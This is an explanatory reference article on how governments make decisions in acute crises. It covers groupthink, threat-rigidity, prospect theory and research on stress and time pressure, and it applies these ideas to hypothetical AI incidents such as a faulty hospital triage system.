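# How well governments decide in an acute crisis, and what this implies for AI incidents

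## What a crisis decision is and how to judge it

A crisis decision is a choice that a government makes when a serious threat leaves it only hours or days to act. President Kennedy's response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 is the classic case. More recent ones include the rescue of the American banks in 2008 and the first British lockdown of 2020. Scholars have studied such decisions since the early 1960s, at first mostly in foreign policy and later also in disasters, epidemics and financial panics. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now cause a crisis too, because an AI system can fail, or someone can misuse it, faster than a legislature can meet. In 2026 the US government had to respond to two AI incidents. To judge how well a government decides in a crisis, we need a definition of crisis that excludes ordinary problems and a standard that doesn't give a government credit only for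 being lucky.

### What makes a crisis acute

In the late 1960s, the political scientist Charles Hermann gave an influential definition of a crisis in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*. He called a situation a crisis if it threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change the choice in front of them, and takes them by surprise. All three conditions are matters of degree and depend on how the decision-makers themselves perceive the situation. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 satisfied all three. President Truman first met his advisers on a Sunday evening and committed American ground troops early that Friday, because they had come to believe that the North would otherwise take the whole peninsula.

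Hermann required all three conditions because he suspected that governments decide differently when they coincide. Officials who are not surprised have probably prepared a plan and will carry it out almost by reflex. In 1948 American officials had months of warning before the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and General Clay, their commander in Germany, had proposed an airlift by early April. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day. A government that is not pressed for time can search widely for ideas. Washington did so during the fifteen weeks of 1947 that began with Britain's sudden notice that it would stop aiding Greece and ended with the Marshall Plan. If the threat is not high, a government may not decide at all. Hermann offered these as hypotheses for others to test and illustrated them with cases.

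*The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) treats a 1989 definition by Rosenthal, Charles and 't Hart as the classic one. It defines a crisis as a serious threat to a system's structure, or to its underlying values and norms, that forces people to make vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. The definition applies to more than states, since a bank network, a hospital or a town is also a system. It also replaces Hermann's criterion of surprise with uncertainty. Officials may not know what is happening, how bad it will get, which remedies would work or how other people will react, even when they have expected the event for years. The Berlin blockade, which Hermann did not class as a crisis because Washington saw it coming, plausibly counts as one under the later definition, as does a pandemic for which a government already has a plan.

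*Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton's study of 81 crises that spilled across borders, found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they decided. But surprise is better treated as something that makes a crisis harder to handle than as part of the definition. An acute crisis, then, is a serious threat that a government must answer quickly and under great uncertainty.

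Slow crises lack this urgency. Boin and his co-authors cite climate change, where experts raise the alarm but most politicians do not worry much about a problem that will outlast their careers. A crisis can also pass from acute to slow and back. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's handbook for managing crises from the centre, separates an acute phase, when officials must act at once to regain control, from an enduring phase, when the situation is stable but the damage continues. Covid-19 had both, and each new variant could bring the acute phase back.

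A routine emergency is urgent and dangerous, but the people in charge know what it is and what to do. Boin and 't Hart, in an earlier chapter also called *The Crisis Approach*, observe that a flood that kills 200 people is more or less routine in Bangladesh and would be a major crisis in Miami or Paris. They attribute the difference to people's experience, values and frames of reference. The difference is presumably partly practical too, because an authority that deals with such floods every few years faces less uncertainty about the next one.

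### Who decides

Hermann argued that the highest officials make the decision in a crisis because so much is at stake and because they can commit the government without going through the usual procedures. A president or prime minister normally has the last word in a small group made up of the heads of the main departments and agencies, called ministers or, in American usage, principals. When Kennedy approved the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, his group included the secretaries of state, defense and the Treasury, the attorney general, the national security adviser and the director of the CIA. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis counted this group among the greatest collections of intellectual talent in the history of American government, but the landing was a disaster.

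The British equivalent is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet senior civil servants, local officials and the emergency services. Before they meet, a team of officials draws up a single verified account of events, risks and assumptions so that every department works from the same facts, according to *Policy making in a crisis*, an Institute for Government guide for civil servants. Staff also write the advice from which ministers choose, so ministers are unlikely to consider an option that no official has thought of.

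Outside experts supply knowledge the government lacks. During the pandemic, the British environment department brought senior people from the food supply chain into a small forum with the power to decide. A review of Whitehall's crisis management, which Civil Service World reported in *'Significant overhaul is needed'*, recommended putting one senior official in charge of each crisis response and requiring that official to ensure ministers hear a range of advice from inside and outside government. In an AI incident, many of the best-informed outsiders would work for the company whose system caused it, which would make a range of advice both harder to get and more important.

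Cabinet decisions are the best documented, but they are not the only ones that matter. Boin and colleagues point out that many pivotal choices emerge from a network of agencies and front-line commanders, and they think that delegating authority usually makes a response more resilient.

### Good decisions and good results

Process quality is how well decision-makers searched for options, weighed evidence and planned for failure, regardless of the result. Outcome quality is how well the result served their stated aims and limited harm.

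Suppose engineers tell a governor at nightfall that a dam has a one in five chance of failing before morning, and that a failure would kill about 400 people in the valley below. The police estimate that evacuating them by bus carries a one in a hundred chance of a fatal crash, with perhaps ten deaths. The expected death toll is therefore 80 if people stay (a fifth of 400) and 0.1 if they leave. The governor orders the buses. The dam holds, but a bus goes off the road and ten people die. Her decision was still a good one, and ignoring the engineers would have been reckless even though nobody would have died.

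People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In five studies, Baron and Hershey (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, yet they rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when things had gone well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but a repeat with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the bias. The students were rating short descriptions, so the results may not apply to historians working from archives, although historians also know how the decisions turned out.

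One safeguard is to score process and outcome separately. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, did this for 19 crises handled by American presidents since the Second World War. They checked each case for seven procedural faults and had outside experts rate the outcomes. They reported that crises with more faults tended to end worse, but other scholars have disputed this result.

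### Janis's procedural faults

The list of faults grew out of Janis's work on failed decisions such as the Bay of Pigs. He took them to be products of groupthink, his name for a group's search for agreement that displaces realistic appraisal of the options. The list is useful without that explanation, since a tired official working alone can commit most of the same faults. Janis's original article has six:

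- The group discusses only a few courses of action, often just two, without first surveying the others.
- It does not re-examine the option it preferred at the start after learning of risks it had missed.
- It does not go back to the options it rejected, to look for hidden benefits or cheaper ways of carrying them out.
- It makes little effort to get information from experts in its own organizations.
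- Its members take an interest in facts and opinions that support the preferred policy and ignore the rest.
- It spends little time on how bureaucratic inertia, political opponents or common accidents might derail the policy, and so has no contingency plan.

Later versions add a seventh, an incomplete survey of objectives, which means the group never settles what it is trying to achieve. Other researchers have proposed more. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, mentions a study of a university board that added the failure to extend the time for reaching a decision. Any study of crises should include this failure, because some deadlines exist only out of habit or because someone announced them, and could be extended.

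Britain's Bounce Back Loans, a pandemic scheme for businesses, show what such a fault can look like. The scheme was running within two weeks of the first proposal, and officials produced a fraud and risk assessment only after it had gone live. The Institute for Government cites a government estimate that this oversight cost between £3.3 billion and £7.7 billion. But the scheme was meant to get money out quickly, so a fair judgment depends on how many hours or days an earlier assessment would have taken. A group must be judged by what it could have done in the time it had, because no group can survey every option in an afternoon.

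The list also depends on good records, because a group that debated its options informally can look careless if no one wrote the discussion down. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the 1987 study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis and attributed its main problems to sources that looked incomplete in light of newer evidence. He also questioned the criteria for a good process.

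### Five tests of a coherent technical policy

Process and outcome still leave out the decision itself. A careful group can issue a muddled order, and an engineer may be able to spot the muddle before any result is in. The five tests below are this reference's own yardstick and not an established scale, although crisis researchers have made several of the points behind them. A technical policy is coherent if it passes all five:

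1. The government has correctly diagnosed the technical fault.
2. The remedy acts on that fault.
3. The people who must carry out the policy can do so with the means they have.
4. The policy fits the government's other rules and treats like cases alike.
5. The policy includes the conditions that would end or change it.

The first test is correct diagnosis, which *Crisis management revisited* ('t Hart and Sundelius, 2013) calls a necessary condition for meeting the other challenges of a crisis. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread a warning signal and applied the correct response to a fault the plant did not have. This made the situation worse, which led them to repeat the response. Test 1 is harsh because it uses knowledge that may arrive only later, so a government can fail it without having been careless. The remedy needs a separate test because officials can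 know exactly what is wrong and still use whatever legal power is most readily available.

The third test reflects a warning from Boin and 't Hart that many hurdles separate a leader's decision from its timely execution in the field, where several organizations must each do their part. An objection to the fourth test also comes from Boin and 't Hart, who write that governments built their bureaucracies for fairness, lawfulness and efficiency, whereas managing a crisis takes improvisation and some breaking of rules. That is true, but a government can suspend a rule and still pass the test if it does so openly and for everyone in the same position. It fails if it contradicts a rule it has left in force, or restricts one company and spares another with the same fault.

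Britain's Homes for Ukraine scheme illustrates the fifth. From 2022 it housed refugees with private hosts, but the government had not planned for the end of the placements, and the number of refugees at risk of homelessness rose. It is usually better to end a measure when a condition is met than on a set date, because the date can arrive before the problem is fixed.

An invented case shows how the tests apply. Hospitals across a country use an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. One Tuesday it starts marking people with dangerously high blood sugar as fit to wait, and two of them die. The cause is a software update that reads some laboratory results in the wrong unit, but the health minister suspects hackers and orders every public hospital to disconnect the system from the internet by midnight.

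The order fails test 1 because nobody has broken in. It fails test 2 because the bad update is already on the hospitals' computers and misreads results just as badly offline. It fails test 3 because small hospitals have no technician on duty at night. It fails test 4 for two reasons. Private clinics that run the same version may carry on, and a safety rule still in force requires hospitals to stay online for the manufacturer's warnings. It fails test 5 because the minister has not said what would allow a hospital to reconnect.

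If she had first spent two hours on the phone with the manufacturer and three hospital laboratories, she could have ordered every site with the update, public or private, to go back to the previous version, which a nurse can do from a menu. The sites would have stayed on that version until a corrected one sorted 500 past cases as well as senior doctors had. This order would have passed all five tests and still gone out before midnight.

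## How threat pushes organizations towards familiar responses

The health minister who suspected hackers took the hospitals offline because that is a standard defence against hackers. A popular explanation of choices like hers is threat-rigidity, the thesis that threat narrows the information people use, concentrates control and pushes people towards familiar responses. The organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lloyd Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed it in 1981 in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, drawing on existing research rather than a study of their own. Some of that research dealt with governments, including work by the political scientists Ole Holsti and Glenn Paige on foreign-policy crises, but the thesis has since become popular mainly in management research.

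### From threat to habit

In this theory, a threat is an outside event or circumstance that leads people to expect harm to their vital interests, as Amabile and Conti (1999) explain in a study of an organization that was cutting staff. The process can start only if people perceive a danger, whether or not it is real.

Suppose a company that runs a national electricity grid faces a series of sudden blackouts. Its staff begin to use less information. An engineer in the control room watches the loudest alarm and misses an odd reading on another screen. The crisis team wants to agree quickly, so it ignores the one member who thinks the cause is something else. Across the company, messages arrive faster than anyone can read them, and managers shorten their reports and rely on what they already know.

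Control then tightens within the crisis team and the company. The team's senior members make more of the decisions, while head office takes over choices that regional managers used to make and enforces written procedures more strictly. With less information and fewer people involved, people tend to fall back on the response they have practised most. The engineer resets the equipment as he has many times before, the team backs the plan its chair already favoured, and the company restarts the grid the way it did after last winter's storm.

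Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarises the 1981 paper by Staw and his colleagues, who expected a group to unite behind its leader when it blames outsiders for a threat and thinks it can win. If members blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, the researchers predicted dissent, unstable leadership and looser control. A cabinet might therefore unite against a foreign hacker but split over a fault in a system that one of its own departments had bought. Staw and his colleagues also suggested that threat, rather than close ties among members, may trigger groupthink, since every case from which Janis built that theory involved an external threat.

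### When habit helps

The 1981 paper argued that a familiar response may be exactly right when conditions have changed only a little, but makes the threat worse when they have changed so much that past learning no longer applies. In a blackout, for example, last winter's plan is probably the quickest way to restore power if another storm has brought down the lines, but it will lead to another blackout if faulty software is tripping the equipment. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) observe that later writers have mostly treated rigidity as a fault. Plotnick and Turoff (2014), in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, reviewed the research for emergency managers and came to a view similar to the 1981 paper's: learned responses sometimes work, but they often do harm when the threat is large, unforeseen and new.

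*Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* (Post, De Smet and colleagues, 2022) tested whether tight control helps in familiar and in unfamiliar emergencies. The study put 216 students, most of them from a Belgian military academy, into 72 teams of three. A fire commander led each team, which also had a police officer and a chemical specialist, and each member had information the other two needed. The researchers picked and coached half of the leaders to give instructions and the other half to ask for ideas. After two practice rounds, the teams had up to ten minutes for each of four emergencies. Two closely resembled the practice rounds, and the other two contained something new, such as far more chemicals than usual or more fires than the team could put out.

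In the familiar emergencies, teams whose leaders gave instructions decided about 80 seconds sooner than teams whose leaders asked for ideas, and scored about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale of accuracy. In the unfamiliar ones, teams whose leaders asked for ideas scored about 10 points higher, and the difference in speed was small enough to be due to chance. These results fit the 1981 condition well, although they come from students in a simulation. They do not show that threat makes leaders more controlling, because the researchers decided which leaders would give instructions.

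Post and her co-authors worry that leaders will mistake a new crisis for a familiar one. People look for evidence that fits what they already believe, so a team may keep applying its routine until it is too late to change. A government likewise can't know whether to trust its habits until it has worked out what kind of threat it faces, and its members must do this while the threat narrows the information they take in.

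### How strong the evidence is

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of research on the thesis that threat makes organizations rigid. They concluded that researchers have departed from its assumptions and core arguments and have done little to develop it. They called for work on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, and for better methods of tracing the effect over time and between levels, for example from a frightened official to a whole department.

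It is plausible that people, groups and organizations all become more rigid under threat in the same way, but nobody has established it. Staw and his co-authors admitted from the start that the studies they combined used overlapping rather than identical ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Their evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s.

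Experiments give some support to the link between threat and rigidity. De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers (2012), in *Coping with intragroup conflict*, found it consistently across three studies of group decisions, one of which used cardiovascular signs to measure whether people felt threatened. However, the threat came from disagreements within the group, not from an outside danger. Experiments on individuals are less consistent. Laycock, in a doctoral thesis, found that people under threat made worse decisions but were less likely to stick with the same choice, because they chased short-term rewards. A government that panics and changes its policy every day would fit this result better than threat-rigidity.

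Little of the evidence concerns governments. In one of the few public-sector field tests, *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes*, Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs (1995) surveyed unionized teachers. The teachers' attitudes were more alike in years when their school districts were negotiating contracts, which is consistent with the thesis. But a contract negotiation is a mild threat compared with a war or an epidemic, and people can share attitudes without making rigid decisions.

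### Whom a threatened group listens to

The claim that control tightens has been challenged most directly. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, showed 78 students at a US Navy technical school pairs of checkerboard patterns and asked which pattern in each pair contained more white. Each student saw a partner on a screen, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman he outranked. The partner was a recording and usually disagreed with him. Some students also expected tear gas to enter the room and believed the team's score depended on them alone.

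Students who outranked their partner listened to him more when they expected the gas, keeping their own answer in 60% of disagreements, compared with 73% when there was no threat. This is the opposite of what we would expect if threat concentrates control. Lower-ranked students also gave way more often under threat, keeping their answer 41% of the time instead of 57%. The task had no right answer, so we can't judge from the study whether listening was wise. The results do suggest that a leader under threat may welcome advice just as subordinates become more reluctant to press theirs. Driskell and Salas cite a dangerous example of that reluctance from aviation, a study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

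In a crisis, influence can come from expertise as well as rank. In *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, Xue (2022) tested whether threat shifts influence to the leader or to the person who knows most. He formed 40 teams of three, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power, and gave some teams a competent expert and others an incompetent one. When asked afterwards who had been most influential, members were more likely to name the expert if the expert was competent, and the leader if not. The groups tended to reach the correct choice either way. Xue takes this as a challenge to threat-rigidity, since control moved to whoever could use it best.

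This is encouraging for governments only if ministers can tell a good expert from a bad one, as Xue's teams evidently could. If they cannot, influence will probably depend on something else, such as rank, confidence or which agency the prime minister already trusts. A fluent expert with the wrong diagnosis may then persuade the others, or a minister may overrule the one engineer who has understood the fault and fall back on habit.

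*When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (Coll, Bain and colleagues) found that accurate feedback on performance helped people identify expertise, but that groups suffered when they received this feedback and the power to decide then went to their worst performer. In a new kind of crisis, ministers may have no record of experts' past performance, but they can start one by asking each expert for a prediction that events will soon test. For example, an engineer who blames a series of blackouts on solar panels should expect the next one around midday, when panels produce most, while one who blames overloaded cables should expect it in the evening, when people use most power. By the next morning, ministers would have some reason to trust one engineer more than the other.

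### Whether losses make leaders bolder

A rival theory predicts that threatened leaders will take more risks. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often the situation they are used to. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose.

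Suppose a finance minister must choose between a certain loss of £1 billion and an even chance of losing either £2 billion or nothing. Both cost £1 billion on average. But the second billion usually hurts less than the first, so losing £2 billion may feel only 1.8 times as bad as losing £1 billion. The gamble feels 0.9 times as bad as the certain loss (half of 1.8), so the minister gambles. If the sums were gains, the second billion would likewise matter less than the first, so the minister would take the certain £1 billion.

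George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argue in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* that prospect theory and threat-rigidity theory concern different losses. Prospect theory applies when people may lose resources, such as money or lives, and have a fairly clear view of their options. Threat-rigidity applies when they feel they are losing control and can't say how likely any result is. The University of Wisconsin tried an unusual way of justifying its budget when the state cut its share of the funding, but pharmacists whose professional independence was under attack kept to behaviour that their profession approved of.

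This is a theory paper, and its examples come from other people's research. An earlier test, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber's *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), separated the two kinds of threat and found the effects on organizations that previous work had predicted. But a crisis can easily involve both. In earlier surveys of managers that George and her co-authors cite, perceptions of the two threats were moderately correlated, at 0.50 to 0.56. When leaders can't tell which threat they face, George and her co-authors expect them to take a conventional action and an unconventional one at the same time and keep the two apart.

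In *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of shipbuilders, Audia and Greve (2006) write that which of the conflicting predictions holds depends mainly on whether managers see poor performance as a gap they can repair or as a threat to the firm's survival. Leaders who hope to recover a loss would take risks, and those who fear for the organization's existence would avoid them. In an acute crisis ministers can move from one view to the other in a day, so neither theory firmly predicts how bold they will be.

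Clark Gilbert, a management scholar who studied newspapers facing the internet, offered another reconciliation in 2005. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization spends its money on, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it works. In his account, threat reduces resource rigidity but increases routine rigidity. A newspaper that feared the internet would invest heavily in a website but run it like a printed paper. He recommended creating a separate unit whose staff could treat the change as an opportunity.

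Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors repeated the work with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies and confirmed it only in part. According to ESCP's summary, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, the prospect of loss made companies spend more freely only when managers felt moderately in control. The prospect of gain could also have this effect if managers felt in control. These companies were adapting to new markets, and a cabinet with one night to act cannot easily set up a separate unit. Still, Gilbert's distinction explains how a government can spend vast sums without doing anything new.

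### Reaching for an existing legal power

Suppose engineers trace the blackouts to a software fault in a foreign company's solar inverters, the boxes that connect rooftop panels to the grid. A million of these inverters are already installed across the country. No law deals with such a fault, but the trade ministry can ban imports of dangerous goods and does so every month.

Threat-rigidity predicts that a few senior ministers will ban the inverters within hours, because a ban is what their officials know how to do. The ban will not stop the million inverters already on roofs from failing. Gilbert's distinction between resources and routines implies that the ministry may receive a lot of new money and spend it on more customs inspectors.

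Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when they feel they are losing, but using an old power can be as risky as using a new one. Ministers who feel they are already losing might order the manufacturer to send an untested correction to every inverter that night, which could end the blackouts or shut down all the panels at once. They might also take a risk with the import ban, by extending it to goods already sold and hoping that the courts allow it.

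A government that uses an old power, as the United States did when it applied export controls to AI models in 2026, is therefore not necessarily being rigid. A new law can take weeks, and the old power may be the only lawful option that works the same day. Better evidence of rigidity would be that ministers never asked what else they could do, or that they responded to the next blackout by tightening the ban. Ministers who know that the ban won't fix the inverters already installed can still sensibly use it to stop the number of faulty ones from growing while the manufacturer tests a correction.

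## How time pressure and stress change judgment

Ministers who ban inverters in the middle of a blackout are usually both frightened and short of time. The threat-rigidity thesis does not separate these two pressures, but experimenters can, by giving people a deadline without a threat or a threat without a deadline. The difference matters to governments because postponing a decision gives ministers more time but may not make them less afraid.

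### What people leave out when time runs short

A thorough way to choose is to score every option on each consideration that matters, weight each score by the consideration's importance and add up the results. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used a computer simulation to compare this method with quicker ones. One quicker method, elimination by aspects, rejects every option that falls below a minimum on the most important consideration, then does the same for the next consideration, and so on until one option is left.

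Suppose a health minister must choose among five sites for an emergency hospital. She could eliminate sites by first rejecting those more than an hour from the city, then those without their own power supply. If she had to stop after ten minutes, she would know at least a little about all five. If she instead studied each site thoroughly before moving to the next, she might know two very well and nothing about the other three.

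The simulation scored each method on a scale where 0 meant choosing at random and 1 meant matching the thorough method with unlimited time. The researchers cut every method off after 50 small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. The thorough method's score fell to about 0.2 in one of the four settings. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate method in three of the four settings. Payne and his co-authors concluded that under a severe deadline it is better to look quickly at every option than to study some of them fully.

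They then tested whether people adapt in this way. Sixteen Duke University students chose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The odds and payoffs were hidden in on-screen boxes that opened only when a student pointed at them, so the computer could record what each student looked at. With 15 seconds per choice instead of unlimited time, the students opened about 17 boxes rather than 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each rather than 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome and compared the gambles one payoff at a time slightly more often, as elimination by aspects requires. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up, but there was only weak evidence that they concentrated on the most likely outcome and none that they changed their method.

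Payne and colleagues inferred from this that people respond to time pressure in three stages. They first try to work faster. If that is not enough, they drop the less important information, and when time is very short they switch to a simpler rule. The sequence is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups, and nobody followed the same person through all three stages. Some psychologists also doubt the last stage, because they have found that people can weigh several pieces of evidence together quickly and with little effort.

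The 15-second limit cut the students' average accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, but by the second half of the session they did about as well with the limit as without it. Ministers in a new kind of crisis are like the students on their first few choices, and they won't have the chance to practise 40 times in under an hour. The students were also shown every option, whereas in a crisis someone has to think of the options first, and frightened people may not consider all of them.

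### What stress does without a deadline

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether threat alone causes premature closure, which means choosing before considering all the available options. He gave 101 undergraduates problems to solve on a computer, each with several possible answers and no time limit. Some students faced a threat of electric shocks they could control, some a threat they could not control, and the rest no threat. Students under threat were significantly more likely to choose prematurely, and they looked through the options less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students looked through the options was also related to whether they answered correctly. Giving a frightened group more time may therefore not be enough, and someone may have to take it through every option.

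One likely reason is that comparing several options is mentally demanding. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, found that stress impairs working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking about a problem).

It is less clear whether stress makes people reckless. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand's 2016 meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty pooled 32 datasets covering 1,829 participants. Stressed people took more risks, chased rewards more and made worse choices, but the overall effect was only 0.17 standard deviations. This means the average stressed person is more inclined to such choices than about 57% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. The effect was larger, at 0.26, in tasks where taking risks was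 a bad strategy, and almost zero in the others.

Other findings suggest that stress can reduce risk-taking. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging experiment, participants chose a risky option less often after stress, perhaps because the safe option took less thought. Fear seems to have a similar effect. Across 68 samples with 9,544 participants, it had a small to moderate correlation (0.22) with less risk-taking.

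Time pressure can make people more or less willing to take risks. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a meta-analysis of 213 effects from 83 papers, found that time pressure increased this willingness in 38.5% of cases and reduced it in 61.5%. It was more likely to make people cautious when they did not know exactly how long they had, and when the outcomes were losses rather than gains. The finding about losses suggests that time pressure may weaken the risk-seeking that prospect theory predicts when people face losses.

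Studies disagree on the popular idea that stress makes people favour whatever pays off soonest. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies in which people chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, and found that stress had no effect on the choice. Laycock's participants, however, did favour short-term rewards under threat. Laycock suggests that results are mixed partly because the threat in most experiments has nothing to do with the decision. A student waiting for an electric shock can't prevent it by picking the right gamble, whereas a minister hopes that the right order will end the danger. Shields and colleagues (2016) found that acute stress improved people's decision-making competence.

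Stress may harm judgment most when people are also short of time. For *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski put 42 people, most of them students, through two sessions on different days. One session included a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two expressionless observers. In both sessions, participants then solved 72 packing problems. Each problem showed eight items with different weights and values, and participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

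The main analysis in *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc 2026) covered the 27 participants whose levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, had clearly risen. Higher cortisol made no detectable difference to their accuracy when they finished in time. When they ran out of time, a typical rise in cortisol (one standard deviation) went with a drop of 4.5 percentage points in accuracy. Participants who were both stressed and out of time also answered "no" more often, and accuracy on problems that did have a solution fell from 83% to 57%, when guessing would have given 50%.

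A cabinet that made the same mistake would conclude that no set of measures within its means could work, even though one could, and might settle for something much cruder. But the researchers had not planned to test the combination of stress and time pressure, and they are now trying to repeat the result. People also run out of time on the problems they find hardest, so the deadline may not have caused all the errors.

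### What leaders wrote as war approached

Researchers don't have physiological measurements of leaders' stress during a crisis, so they study what leaders wrote. Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, analysed messages among the leaders of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain in the weeks before the First World War, comparing the last week (29 July to 4 August) with the month before it. As the crisis worsened, leaders referred to time more often. They also came to believe that they had no choice, but that their enemies still had several options. The German Kaiser told Tsar Nicholas of Russia that Nicholas could still prevent disaster, while the Tsar believed much the same about the Germans.

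Some of the time pressure was imaginary. No country in 1914 could disable another with one quick blow, but Holsti found that leaders increasingly believed their enemies could and would. He argued that being able to wait helps only if leaders think waiting will pay and believe that the other side thinks so too. (In 1962 Kennedy could debate in private for days because the Soviets did not know that he had found their missiles.)

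Holsti also describes steps whose consequences leaders did not foresee. On 25 July the Tsar approved his ministers' plan to mobilize four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilizing the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. When the German chancellor asked the Kaiser to leave the German fleet in Norway, the Kaiser refused and cited the Russian ships in the Baltic.

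In 1977, the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock compared several crises using a measure called integrative complexity, which scores a text from 1 to 7 for how many viewpoints it distinguishes and how far it connects them. If a minister wrote during a blackout that a foreign company was to blame and the government must stop it, her statement would score 1. It would score much higher if she wrote that the company's software and the country's old cables might both be at fault, that a ban would protect new customers but could slow the repair, and that the government should therefore ban new sales only until the company has tested a fix. The score measures the structure of an argument, so a complex case for a terrible policy can still score high.

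Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of leaders' messages in two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) and three that did not (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). Complexity was lower in the crises that ended in war. As the crises neared their peak, it fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that when British and German newspapers and diplomats reported statements in 1914, they exaggerated the desire for power in the other side's and played it down in their own side's, which made each country seem more threatening to the other. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 followed a different pattern.

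Leaders in 1914 may have decided on war first and sent simpler messages afterwards, since a leader who has already decided to fight has good reason to be blunt. If so, the messages would not show that stress simplified leaders' thinking and that this caused the war. Holsti cites the sociologist Theodore Abel, who argued in 1941 that governments decide on war after careful calculation and long before the fighting starts. Leaders might also exaggerate their lack of choice to shift the blame, although Holsti found much the same pattern in their most private documents.

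A third possibility is that the situation both left leaders fewer choices and made war more likely. Levy, a political scientist who studied the July 1914 crisis, concluded that war was already probable when the Austrian archduke was assassinated, and that leaders had only a little room for manoeuvre and lost more of it as the crisis went on. If he was right, those who wrote that they had no choice were describing their position fairly accurately. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilizing against Austria alone. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Moltke, replied that "an army of a million cannot be improvised." Calmer leaders would have faced the same problem, because planners had not prepared alternatives years earlier.

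Five crises are too few to distinguish between these explanations statistically. The experiments show that threat and haste can narrow a person's search, so it is reasonable to suspect that they had some of this effect in 1914. How much they contributed to the war is unknown.

### When a quick judgment can be trusted

Some people decide well at great speed. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and found that they seldom compared options. A commander would recognize the kind of fire from the colour of the smoke or the feel of a floor and think of an action that usually works. He would then imagine carrying it out and go ahead unless he foresaw a problem. Considering only one option often works for him, even though it resembles premature closure, because his experience has already ruled out most of the others.

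In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, agreed on when it deserves trust. The situation must contain signs that reliably predict what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

Professional chess meets both conditions. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) compared more than 215,000 moves with the choices of a far stronger computer program. Players were more likely to find the best move when they decided faster. In the longest games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of finding the best one, even after the researchers adjusted for the position's complexity.

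Sunde and colleagues suggest that players think longer when a position puzzles them, so the link between longer thinking and worse moves does not mean that thinking made the moves worse. They also found that players did better when they had more time left on the clock. If an engineer who normally answers at once starts to hesitate, ministers should probably treat her hesitation as a sign that the case is unfamiliar rather than tell her to hurry.

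Ministers have good reason to trust their instincts about how colleagues, journalists and voters will react. Someone who has spent 20 years in politics has made hundreds of such guesses and has usually learned within days whether she was right. But she has probably never dealt with a failure of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Even the engineers who built the model may not learn for weeks whether their first explanation of the failure was correct. Developers also replace their models so often that the signs people learn to recognize in one model may mislead them about the next.

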